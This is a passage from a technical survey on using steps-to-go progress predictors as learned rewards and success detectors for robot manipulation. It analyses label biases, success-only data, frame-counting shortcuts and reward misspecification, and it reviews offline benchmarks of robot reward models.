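The analysis so far has treated d as exact, as if the network knew how long the task would still take. In fact the network trains only on recordings, and its label is the gap t′ − t between a frame and the moment at which that recording reached the goal. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would learn

$$d(o,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,t'-t \;\big|\; o_t = o,\ \text{the recording reaches } g \text{ at } t'\,\big].$$

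A steps-to-go model estimates the average number of steps remaining in one set of recordings, excluding attempts that never reached the goal. A robot in the same position might need many more or many fewer steps than that average, or might have no chance of finishing.

### The demonstrator's pace

Liang and colleagues point out that slower demonstrators produce larger labels for the same stage of a task. If one operator needs 10 steps to insert a peg from a given position, another needs 30, and both appear equally often, d is 20 at that position. A uniform slowdown would do little harm because it would only increase the scale of the reward, but a pace that varies with the situation is worse.

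Suppose a practised operator always gripped the peg from above and took 10 steps to insert it, while a novice always gripped it from the side and took 25. The robot can insert it in 10 steps with either grip. If it starts with the side grip and inserts the peg directly, the steps-to-go estimate d falls by 2.5 per step, for a return of 16.3 at γ = 0.9. If it first spends four steps changing to the top grip, the return is 17.2, because changing grip lowers d by 15. The 14-step route earns more only because the slower operator recorded the side-grip demonstrations.

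Pauses in a demonstration concentrate the reward on the movements into and out of the pause. Suppose a demonstrator holds the peg still above the socket for 20 steps and then needs 10 more. The paused frames look identical but have labels from 30 down to 11, so a model that takes single images predicts their mean, 20.5, for all of them. The step into the paused position and the step out of it then each get a reward of 10.5, while equally useful steps elsewhere get 1.

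The label also depends on when the recording stops. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each recording a completion cutoff because some recordings continue after the task is done. Without the cutoff, if a recording runs 15 steps past completion, the finished scene gets labels from 15 down to 0. Their mean is 7.5, which is too high to fall below a small success threshold.

Detours in the demonstrations also increase the steps-to-go labels, though their effect may average out. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a toy navigation task in which the demonstrations visit five waypoints before heading for the target. Training on d still brought the policy close to the optimal route, presumably because positions near the target had lower labels on average than distant ones.

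One could instead estimate the fastest recorded time. Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, do this for recordings that don't follow shortest paths. Their network also predicts a distribution over the number of steps k, but they reduce it to a soft minimum:

$$\hat d(s,g) = -\alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-k/\alpha}\big].$$

As α shrinks, this estimate approaches the smallest k that has any probability. The method doesn't use the exact minimum because small errors in the network's probabilities would distort it. For the peg that takes 10 or 30 steps, α = 2 gives 11.4 instead of the average of 20. But the method assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. If results vary by chance, the fastest recording may only have been fast because of luck.

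### When the data contain only successes

To build the success-only data for the simulated Aloha task, Ghasemipour and colleagues recorded 800 human demonstrations, trained a small policy on them, and used that policy to generate datasets of 5,000 to 15,000 successful rollouts. So d measures how many more steps the small policy took to finish in the rollouts where it succeeded.

Suppose the demonstrator always finishes in 10 steps from state A. From state B, it finishes in 5 steps one time in five and otherwise fails. A model trained only on the successes learns d = 10 for A and d = 5 for B, so it rates B as closer to the goal. The success rate doesn't affect these estimates. B's label would still be 5 if the demonstrator succeeded from there only one time in five hundred, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

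This also undermines the identity used to split the reward, which says that −d is the demonstrators' value function. If every step before the goal has a reward of −1, a failed attempt keeps accumulating negative reward until it stops, and d does not include that reward.

A policy trained on d won't necessarily choose B, because it experiences failures during practice and the reward can fall when they happen. Its choice depends largely on what the model predicts after a failure, and the model's training data contained no failures. The table assumes that γ = 0.9 and that the robot starts at d = 12 and can reach either A or B in one step. The robot then moves at the demonstrator's pace, and after a failed attempt d jumps to the value shown and stays there.

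| d after a failure from B | Return through A | Return through B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.9 | −10.3 |
| 5 (no change) | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

If the model detects the failure, the reward strongly discourages the policy from taking B. If d doesn't change after the failure, the two routes earn almost the same reward, even though B fails four times in five and the other route always succeeds. If the failed scene looks nearly finished, B earns more reward.

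Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analysed a similar error in policies that imitate recordings with good outcomes. In their gambling example, one action always pays 1, while another has a 50% chance of paying 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A policy that imitates every recording with a payoff of 1 gambles a third of the time and has an average payoff of −0.17, however much data it has.

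They prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, imitating recordings with a given outcome reliably produces that outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of how the environment responds to actions. If the demonstrator fails at B because it often chooses bad actions, a better policy can avoid them, and 5 steps is a fair estimate of what's possible. If the peg slips at random, no policy can finish reliably. Success-only data give the same label in both cases.

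Adding failed attempts doesn't help if goals are assigned in hindsight, so that any state a recording reaches can serve as the goal for its earlier frames. The loss used by Ghasemipour and colleagues allows this, and Hejna and colleagues train on all pairs of states within a recording. Suppose a robot tries to push a cube to a star but leaves it in a corner. The recording then counts as a success at pushing the cube into the corner and adds nothing to the estimate for the star. For the same reason, the dead end in Hartikainen and colleagues' example isn't counted.

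A value function with an explicit failure penalty can rank A and B correctly. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a failure adds a penalty of C, and failures from B also take five steps. Then A has a value of −10 and B has a value of −(5 + 0.8C), so A is better for any C above 6.25. At C = 100, B has a value of −85. The value function in RECAP from Amin and colleagues includes such a penalty. Someone has to label the failures and choose C, which sets how much time the robot should spend to avoid a risk. At C = 100, avoiding a 1% chance of failure is worth one extra step.

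### Limits of a single number

The steps-to-go recipe has no output meaning that the task will never be finished. The mean prediction, d, can't exceed the largest bin, which is 300 steps in Aloha and 100 in LanguageTable, where 100 is the upper percentile of episode lengths. If a block in LanguageTable needs 150 more steps and the robot reduces this to 110, a model that predicts the maximum of 100 both times gives no reward for those 40 steps of progress.

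The ceiling also limits the penalty for disasters. If a block falls off the table when d = 90, the robot loses at most 10, whereas it could lose 90 if the block fell when d = 10. Huang and colleagues use 256 bins that extend to 636 seconds, with finer spacing near zero, where most labels lie. This raises the ceiling, but the model still assigns a finite time to an irrecoverable failure.

Taking the mean causes a separate problem when the distribution has several peaks. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, point out that the mean can fall between two plausible task stages and match neither. For example, the robot may hold a bottle in much the same way before and after scanning it. If the two stages have 40 and 4 steps left and the image doesn't show which is the current one, giving them equal probability produces a mean of d = 22.

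With the dropped peg, the future was uncertain. The two peaks represented a quick save and a slow recovery, and the mean was a reasonable summary of the time the demonstrators would need. With the bottle, however, the task is at a definite stage that the camera doesn't show. If the next image shows that 4 steps remain, the robot receives a reward of 18 for the clearer view, even if it has done nothing useful. A policy could learn to seek views that resemble the later stage.

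REMORA, a model by Wang, Niu and colleagues, predicts a distribution over progress from 0 to 1 and selects the peak closest to its previous estimate. On a bottle-scanning task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, this method had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same distributions. On a parcel-handling task, where only one of 196 test episodes contained a mistake, the median was very slightly better.

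The comparison supports tracking peaks when executions go wrong, but the alternative was a median, so it doesn't measure how much error the mean introduces. A model that tracks peaks may also stay on the wrong peak if it starts there.

### Reading the clock instead of the scene

Models that take video as input can also learn to track elapsed time. Demonstrations of the same task often have similar lengths, so elapsed time can predict remaining time quite well. If the lengths are spread evenly from 36 to 44 steps, subtracting the elapsed steps from 40 gives an average error of 2.2 steps for most of the episode.

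A steps-to-go prediction that fell by one at every step, whatever happened in the scene, would be useless as a reward. A robot that stood still would receive +1 per step, the same as one working at the demonstrators' pace, and after about 40 steps the success detector would mark the task as done.

In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict what percentage of an activity was complete, using videos of cooking, surgery and everyday actions. They then trained the same networks with every frame replaced by random noise. Networks without memory could do no better than always predicting 50%. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next, approached the accuracy of a simple baseline that outputs the average progress at each frame number. These networks must have been counting frames, because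 the noise contained no information about the activity.

On two of the three datasets, two of the recurrent networks did worse with real video than with noise, because they overfitted to visual details of the training videos. The surgery videos contained useful visual information, but even there the best networks only slightly beat frame counting. These results show that a network can learn to count frames from progress labels alone, but they don't show how often robot reward models do this. The videos varied a lot in length, and some activities, such as walking a dog, had no clear endpoint.

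Models that take multiple frames at once can do this without a recurrent memory, and Huang and colleagues describe several shortcuts they can use. If the frames are evenly spaced, the labels fall by equal amounts, so the model can learn a standard curve. If the frames are in chronological order, their position in the sequence indicates progress. If the model outputs a value for each frame, it can extrapolate from the values before it.

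To suppress these shortcuts, Huang and colleagues sample frames at irregular times, shuffle their order in half of the training sequences, and keep each value prediction from using the others during training. Shuffling mattered most in their tests. Without it, the model's rank agreement with graded rollouts fell from 0.70 to 0.16.

A simpler defence is to give the model very little history. Ghasemipour and colleagues' LanguageTable model receives only the current and previous frames, so it can't count frames from the start of an episode. But a short history makes it harder to distinguish stages that look alike. In Wang and colleagues' parcel task, extending a four-frame model's history from 0.1 to 3 seconds reduced the average error from 1.49 to 1.14 percentage points. REMORA's recurrent memory reduced it to 1.10.

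Wang, Niu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that history resolves ambiguity. I'm more cautious about the recurrent memory, because almost every test episode was free of mistakes, and counting frames would also work well on such episodes.

### Why low error on demonstrations isn't enough

Once practice begins, the policy reaches states that no demonstrator visited. Ghasemipour and colleagues call this a key challenge for reward models trained on demonstrations, which may include neither failures nor recoveries. They suggest labelling rollouts from robot policies as one remedy. Without such data, the network still outputs an estimate for a peg wedged under the socket, but it was never trained on a label for that state. Training steers the policy towards states where d is too low, so errors in both directions don't simply cancel.

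Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that low error on a dataset doesn't guarantee a good policy. Let R be the intended reward, R̂ the learned reward, and D the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. They measure the error as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|\,\big]}{\max R-\min R}.$$

Regret here is how far the policy's return falls below the best possible return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

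Their negative result is that a bad policy, with a regret of at least L, can be optimal under a learned reward whose error is below ε. Such a reward exists whenever the state-action pairs the policy visits have a total probability below ε in the data.

The proof constructs that reward from R by assigning the maximum reward to every pair the bad policy visits and leaving the rest unchanged. The error is below ε because the changes affect less than a fraction ε of the data and none exceeds the full range of R. The bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

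Large environments allow many such policies. Suppose 1,000 bad policies share no state-action pairs. Their probabilities in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of at most 0.1%. Then no dataset can rule out a bad outcome at an error tolerance above 0.1%.

If the data give every state-action pair a nonzero probability, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair, so the guarantee is practically useless for camera images.

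The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions and a policy that fully optimises the learned reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. This worst-case result proves that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that ordinary training is likely to find it.

The construction also doesn't carry over directly to the steps-to-go reward. The construction's reward can be at its maximum at every step, even around a loop, whereas changes in d sum to zero over a loop. But a smaller error can have a similar effect. Suppose d is accurate except when the peg lies behind the socket, where it predicts 1 step instead of 80. If one in 2,000 held-out frames shows this view, the error adds only 0.04 steps to the average. A policy that learns to put the peg there gets nearly the full reward,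 and if the success threshold is 1 step, the episode ends before d can rise again.

A test on held-out demonstrations could therefore miss the problem, and will miss it if all the demonstrations avoid that position. The test also compares d with recorded times rather than with the intended reward. In the example with A and B, the model matches every recorded time exactly and still rates the riskier state as closer. A good test result can also become less informative during training, because the reward model is frozen while the policy keeps changing, and the states the policy visits may grow less like those in the test.

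## Testing progress predictors on recorded robot videos

An offline test runs a progress predictor on fixed recordings and compares its output with the time order of the frames, human judgements of which run went better, or labels for what the robot had achieved at each moment. It requires no policy training or robot time, so one team can compare dozens of models on the same videos. Time order requires no labelling, which helps explain why so many papers use it, but it is the weakest of the three standards.

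### Agreement with the clock

Value-order correlation (VOC), the standard test of progress predictors, is usually Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the order of the frames in a successful video. Rank the n frames by predicted progress, and let $D_i$ be the difference between frame i's rank and its position in the video. If no two predictions are equal,

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

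A score of 1 means that every frame gets a higher prediction than the one before it. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model whose predictions rise only from 0.50 to 0.51 can still score 1. For a steps-to-go model, the predicted progress is −d.

In the earlier example of the dropped peg, d went 6, 4, 2, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1. The run succeeded, and the rise to 9 was the correct response to the drop. Yet the VOC of these predictions is 0.38, because frames after the drop rank below frames before it. A predictor that ignores the images and outputs the elapsed time would score 1. Wang, Niu and colleagues point out that VOC can penalise correctly predicted falls in progress, so they compare predictions with labels that fall during mistakes.

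RRM-Bench-1K, a November 2026 benchmark of robot reward models by Liang and colleagues, includes a clock of this kind as a control. The clock's VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any model that saw the videos. The benchmark computes VOC as a Pearson correlation, which reaches 1 only if the predictions rise in a straight line, as the clock's do. A model can therefore have a high VOC without having learned anything about the task.

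*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. The score, Cycle-VOC, is the average of the predictions' correlation with rising progress in the forward half and their correlation with falling progress in the reverse half. A predictor that only tracks elapsed time gets +1 in the forward half and −1 in the reverse half, so it scores 0.

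This improvement is easy to make, but a reversed video doesn't closely resemble a real failure. Liang and colleagues note, about training on rewound videos, that a real setback such as a dropped object unfolds forwards in time. A model could therefore detect backward playback but fail to detect a dropped object.

### Labelling what the robot has achieved

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. They come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standardised tasks with real robots. The policies responded to their own camera images throughout, so the failures are the policies' own rather than staged. There are fewer runs than videos because up to three cameras recorded each run, and some videos pair part of a run with a narrower instruction.

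To label a run, annotators first wrote down what the instruction requires, including which objects must end up where and in what order. They then went through the video frame by frame and marked each completion, failed attempt, loss and retry. A program turned these marks into a score over time. Credit for an object that has to stay in place is lost if the robot later knocks it away, but credit for a required action remains after the robot moves on. In one run, the robot's task was to put books back on a shelf, but it then swept the shelf off the table, so the score dropped to zero. Adding up completed actions would have given a final score of 0.25.

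Four sets of videos, which Liang and colleagues call contrast suites, separate the task from cues that usually accompany it:

- In the first, the robot makes the right motion without the required effect. It wipes with an empty gripper, for example, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- In the second, the manipulation works but breaks a constraint in the instruction, as when the robot puts a product in the wrong basket.
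- The third contains achievements that the robot later undoes, alongside ones that last.
- The fourth shows runs from a camera that misses the decisive moment. In one, the robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer while the wrist camera faces the drawer's front.

The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, 7 general-purpose vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 1 decision model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The results differ sharply between judging a finished run and judging a single moment within it.

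### Ranking finished runs

For each of 28 tasks with runs that differed in how much they completed, Liang and colleagues picked the run with the highest final score. With scores from GPT-6.1 Sol, the chosen run was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, and 44% for a random pick. The scores were also useful for filtering out incomplete runs. All of the top 10% of runs by Robometer score were fully complete, as were 93% of the top 10% by RoboReward score, whereas a random selection would have contained 47%.

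But some models scored failed runs nearly as high as successful ones. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed runs from the first two suites reached the median final score of completed runs on the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. Detecting success is even harder, because it requires a threshold that works for each run on its own, which a good ranking doesn't provide.

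*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared reward models with human judgement. It used recordings from RoboArena, where human evaluators run several policies on the same task from similar starting positions and score each run from 0 to 100. The test covered 723 tasks with two to six runs each. For every pair of runs with different human scores, Tian and colleagues added up a model's rewards over each run and checked whether the totals put the pair in the same order as the human scores.

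The tests covered three models: GVL with GPT-5 as its vision-language model, Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, which learns from demonstrations and from artificially altered copies that stand in for failures. On pick-and-place tasks, the three models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

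The decline with difficulty is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain because some categories have few tasks. Pick-and-place has 427, while tool use has 47 and pouring has 30. The scoring method may also have lowered the models' accuracy somewhat. GVL and ReWiND predict a level of progress for each frame, so summing over frames favours a robot that gets close to the goal early and stays there over one that finishes late. This is the weakness of level-based rewards discussed in the comparison of reward designs, and it comes from the summation, not the individual predictions. Liang and colleagues avoided it by using final scores.

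Tian and colleagues also report that the models over-reward unsafe behaviour, but they give only examples and don't measure how often it happens. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The team attributes such errors to the lack of failed and unsafe runs in training data.

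The lid did reach the table in these examples, so we should not expect a progress predictor that estimates only how much of the lifting and placing remains to lower its score for collisions. If the robot should also avoid collisions, the training labels or the reward formula would need to account for them.

### Credit from moment to moment

A progress-difference reward depends on changes within a run, so the most relevant test is whether a model's prediction rises when the task advances and falls when the task is set back. RRM-Bench-1K checks this once per second, wherever the labelled score changes. Of these 17,381 changes, 1,702 (9.8%) are falls.

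For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well final scores match the order of labelled completion across all pairs of runs on the same task. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

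| Model | VOC | Ranking of final scores (τ) | Rising F1 | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock control | 1.000 | 0 | 0.95 | – | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.410 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.893 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.783 | 0.153 | 0.507 | 0.235 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.829 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
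| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.919 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

The clock's rising F1 of 0.95 is higher than any model's in the table because nine in ten changes are rises. The models differ on falls, and none handles them well. In a typical 1,000 changes, 98 are falls. Robometer would catch about 26 of these and would also predict about 117 falls while the task was advancing. Its prediction rises at 74% of real setbacks, so a robot trained on the change in its prediction would be rewarded for them.

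The models fail in different ways. RoboReward's five-point scale is so coarse that its output doesn't change on 73% of the scored transitions. Most specialised models instead fluctuate, and the median model signals a setback about 25% of the time even while the task is advancing. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was given all the frames at once and output a completion percentage for each, rarely predicted a setback. Its predicted setbacks were usually real, but it missed three quarters of those that occurred.

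The prompt also affects the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.528 across rising and falling F1 with GVL's shuffled-frame method, 0.564 with frames in order, and 0.621 when it compared two neighbouring frames at a time. A robot-training experiment that changes the prompt therefore can't rely on the old result.

Liang and colleagues also looked at what caused each fall. About half came at the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% followed a drop or a failed release. Only 54 of the 1,702 falls followed a placement at a wrong destination, and 66 followed the loss of something the robot had already achieved. Falling F1 therefore mainly measures how a model responds to failed attempts, drops and failed releases.

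Wrong placements are much harder to detect than drops. The general-purpose models all predicted a fall in progress much more often than usual on the 704 falls that followed a drop or failed release, but hardly more often than usual on the 54 wrong placements. Robometer did better than most on wrong placements, but no specialised model caught more than half of them. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a model can recognise a wrong placement only by checking the basket against the instruction. This is the same kind of error as the wrong-object failure with the cabinet drawers.

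Robometer detected 55% of the lost achievements, although it predicts a fall only about 15% of the time overall. VLAC-Cut has the best falling F1 of the specialised models in this test but detected only 15% of the lost achievements. These percentages are rough because they come from 66 cases in a small number of runs, but they suggest that an average over all falls is a poor guide to which model would detect a shelf being knocked over.

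Liang and colleagues tested whether each evaluator's output correlated more with elapsed time or with the labelled task state on 131 runs that had setbacks or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with elapsed time was higher on most runs. It was higher on 75% of runs for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two correlations usually differed only slightly, though, with a median gap of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. Elapsed time and task state still advance together for much of a failed run, so this comparison can't easily distinguish an evaluator that tracks only elapsed time from one that mostly recognises progress but misses the setbacks.

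Of 26 evaluators, 24 did worse when the camera couldn't see the decisive moment. None of them has an output for "can't tell from this view". When Liang and colleagues asked models to compare neighbouring frames from views with no visible evidence about the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55–99% of transitions. Extra cameras helped models that take each view as a separate input, such as Robo-Dopamine. A lab that plans to use one of these models as a reward should probably get its camera placement right before comparing models by F1.

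### Models that predict the time remaining

The 27 evaluators did not include the steps-to-go model of Ghasemipour and colleagues. The most similar evaluators tested were RynnValue, which predicts seconds to completion, and Robo-ValueRL, which predicts remaining steps.

RynnValue-4B has one of the lowest VOCs in the table but ranks finished runs better than RoboReward and VLAC-Cut do. Ninety percent of the runs that the larger RynnValue-8B scored highest were fully complete. Anyone judging by VOC alone would have rejected a model that is quite good at telling complete runs from incomplete ones.

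RynnValue-4B's moment-to-moment predictions are less useful. In 1,000 changes in progress, it would catch about 50 of the 98 decreases, nearly twice as many as Robometer, but would raise about 275 false alarms. RynnValue was also among the models most affected by a hidden view. The average of its rising and falling F1 dropped by 0.12 for the smaller version and 0.13 for the larger.

The test may understate RynnValue's ability to detect falls in progress, because the model received only eight evenly spaced frames from each video. Liang and colleagues interpolated the values for the seconds between them. In the longest videos, which run to nearly two minutes, the frames are about 15 seconds apart, so a robot could drop an object and pick it up again between two frames. Robometer received the same number of frames and has the same limitation.

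Robo-ValueRL, which takes several camera views at once, did worse. It predicted falling progress on roughly half of all transitions, whether or not the task was advancing. Its falling precision was 0.105, barely above the 0.098 expected from random guessing, so its per-second rewards on these tasks were close to random.

RynnValue did worse in a second test. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,101 recordings from 90 tasks. About 60% of the recordings show failure or only partial success. The benchmark tests whether a model puts pairs of frames in the right order, or treats them as equal when their progress labels differ by no more than 10 percentage points. The smaller version of RynnValue averaged 33.9% and the larger one 40.7%, while Robometer and RoboReward reached 60–70% on the same comparisons.

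Much of that gap could come from the rule for ties. Two progress scores counted as a tie if they were within 10 points, which is about two seconds on a 20-second task, but two time predictions had to be within 0.1 seconds. If a robot stalls and RynnValue's estimate drifts from 12.0 to 12.2 seconds, the pair counts as an error. RynnValue did worst within unsuccessful runs, where stalls are presumably common, which fits this explanation. The comparison also included the team's own competing model, Yuheng, which receives frames from a reference demonstration that RynnValue can't use.

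It is unclear how far these results apply to the original steps-to-go recipe. RynnValue and Robo-ValueRL scored videos of robots and tasks without further training on them, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues trained their predictor on demonstrations from the environment where it later supplied rewards, which should make the job much easier. The results are more relevant to downloading a general time-to-go model and using it on a new robot without further training. They suggest that the model's per-second changes would be too noisy to trust without checking them on the task at hand.

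### Mistakes, retries and recovery

Several datasets from 2026 concentrate on runs that go wrong and then continue. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) explains that ordinary labels handle these badly because most methods label progress as rising steadily, even through the hesitation, imprecise movements and repeated attempts in human demonstrations. Steps-to-go labels have the same defect, since within any one recording they fall by exactly one per step, even while the operator fumbles. The rise in d after the robot drops the object can only come from comparing many recordings, in which frames with the object on the table tend to have larger labels than frames with it in the gripper.

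Zhihao Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, keep, repeat or reverse the frames in stretches of a demonstration, so that the progress label they train on rises, stays flat or drops. They report that their model leads on a test they built themselves, Suboptimal-Value-Bench, which has 800 recordings of 15 tasks with hesitation and retries. This is encouraging, but a lead over models trained without falling labels isn't very surprising, because repeated and reversed frames roughly imitate the hesitation and retries in the test.

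ReSTEP, an October 2026 dataset from Wang, Niu and colleagues, labels every real mistake frame by frame. It contains 3,156 runs of parcel handling and medicine-bottle scanning, about 15.7 hours of video. In 263 of the runs, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing the gripper on nothing or dropping an object. All the runs end in success, so ReSTEP can test how a model follows recovery but not whether it recognises a situation the robot can't recover from.

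Its progress labels are also designed to fall no faster during an error than they were rising before it. If the label was rising by 0.2 points per frame and the error lasts 20 frames, the label falls by at most 4 points, however much work the robot has to redo. A steps-to-go model that correctly predicts a long recovery would therefore be marked wrong.

On the bottle task, Wang, Niu and colleagues compared their model REMORA with SARM, an earlier model that tracks the stages of a task. Both models' predictions were within about 3.5 percentage points of the labels on average. SARM ordered the frames slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959, but its predictions were much more jittery. The slope of its progress curve changed by 0.017 on average from one frame to the next, while true progress over a run of about 580 frames is only 0.0017 per frame. A reward calculated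 at every frame would consist mostly of noise, despite the near-perfect ordering. REMORA's jitter was a third as large, which is still about three times the true progress per frame.

This noise is less damaging than it looks if the errors at different frames are independent, because most of them cancel when the rewards are summed. Calculating the reward over longer intervals would also help. Still, a paper that reports only rank correlation leaves out the amount of noise, which directly affects training.

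*RoboValue* has the most systematic test of recovery. Liu, Du and colleagues recorded sets of runs that begin with the same failure and then branch. The robot carries on without fixing the mistake in one branch, fixes it in another, and tries but fails to fix it in the third. The predicted progress should fall at the initial failure in all three. It should rise during a recovery attempt, then keep rising if the attempt succeeds and fall again if it fails. A model gets credit for a branch only if its prediction moves in the right direction during every part.

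The published leaderboard combines this test and one for locating the moment of failure into a single score, which can be negative. Flora scored highest among the models without task-specific examples, with only 15.6. Ten of the 17 models scored below zero, including both versions of RynnValue, at −13.3 and −9.9. RynnValue-4B ranked third of the 17 on understanding the task and its instruction, with 58.4, so its low score on failures doesn't reflect a general inability to interpret the scene.

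However, a model that predicts remaining time can lose points here even when its predictions are correct. Suppose a robot has to pack three items, drops the first, and packs the other two without going back. The remaining time falls as the second and third items go in, because only the first is left to pack. *RoboValue* counts any overall rise in value during an uncorrected error as a mistake. This difference in what value means may explain some of RynnValue's low score. It doesn't explain missing the initial failure, since a drop also increases the remaining time.

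### What fixed videos can't show about optimisation

In an offline test, the model's predictions don't affect the recordings, but during training they change what the robot does next, so a rare error can become common, as with the peg behind the socket. Wrong placements account for only 3% of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K, but a policy trained on a model that rewards them could learn to end most episodes with one.

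The direction scores also leave out every moment when the labelled task state doesn't change, so they don't measure how much reward a robot could collect by waving its gripper next to the object. They also check the sign of a change but not its size. If a model compares pairs of frames and gives +0.3 for lifting a block and −0.1 for dropping it, both signs are right and its direction score is perfect, but a robot that keeps lifting and dropping the block gains 0.2 each time. This can't happen with steps-to-go predictions that depend only on the current image, because the same image always gets the same d.

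Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how strongly it is optimised against. The strongest models rank finished runs correctly, which is enough for choosing the best of several. Training a policy requires a reward that falls when progress is lost, and in their assessment no evaluated model is ready for that use. They suggest testing a model first on choosing between candidate actions, then on rejecting behaviour known to be bad, then on small policy updates, and finally on full training.

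Poor offline scores don't rule out successful training. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of rollouts, but errors tied to something the robot controls do not. For example, two models could have the same falling F1 and each wrongly predict a fall in a quarter of their predictions during good progress. If one model's errors are random, learning will be slower but may still reach the right behavior. If the other's occur whenever the gripper covers the peg, the robot learns to keep its gripper away from the peg.

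## How reliable are success detectors built from progress predictions

A practice episode should end when the robot succeeds. Otherwise, as Ghasemipour and colleagues point out, much of the collected data shows the robot idle after finishing the task. If a push takes 40 steps and the episode runs for 100, the last 60 steps contain nothing useful. Ending the episode also fixes the reward at the progress made by then, even if the block rolls away a moment later.

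On a real robot, either a person or a model using the camera images has to judge success. The steps-to-go recipe's rule, d ≤ s, needs no extra training, but it makes prediction errors near zero much more harmful. An error of three steps slightly changes a couple of rewards halfway through a task, but near the end it can stop a failed attempt and count it as a success.

### Thresholding a count or training a classifier

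The usual alternative is a yes/no classifier. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained alongside the model's progress output. Frames from before completion are labeled 0 and completed frames are labeled 1. Completed frames are much rarer, so the loss gives them more weight. The team also left out frames just short of completion because they are visually ambiguous. This keeps contradictory labels out of the training data, but the classifier is then not trained on near misses, where the decision is hardest.

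Steps-to-go labels fall by one at each step, so the last three frames of a demonstration have the labels 2, 1 and 0. Every earlier frame also helps the network learn where the end is. A success classifier, by contrast, gets 40 negative examples and only one positive from a 40-step demonstration. This could explain why thresholding the predicted steps-to-go might need less data than training a classifier.

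The threshold also applies to a mean, which makes it cautious about disasters. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to the task being finished and a 10% probability to its needing 60 more steps, because the peg may have fallen behind the socket. Then d is 6, and a threshold of 2 doesn't fire. A classifier that output 90% would easily pass a cut-off of 0.6. In general, Markov's inequality says that

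$$P(\text{steps-to-go} \ge k) \le \frac{d}{k},$$

so if d is at most 2, the network gives a probability of at most 10% to needing 20 or more steps.

Using the mean does little to prevent false positives on near misses. If the network gives equal probability to a finished task and to one that needs 3 more steps, the mean d is 1.5 and the detector reports success. Using the mean doesn't help when the network gives nearly all its probability to the wrong answer. A classifier has an advantage here because it can train on failed attempts by labelling their final frames 0, which steps-to-go labels don't allow.

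Both kinds of detector can also fire wrongly at any frame they check, so an error rate that looks negligible for single images may not be negligible for whole episodes. If a detector wrongly fires on 0.1% of unfinished frames, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly end about 10% of failed attempts that last 100 frames and 26% of those that last 300. The true figures would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and real errors come in clusters. Waiting for several low readings in a row removes brief errors, but it doesn't help if the robot has stopped in a position that looks finished.

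### The evidence that thresholding is robust

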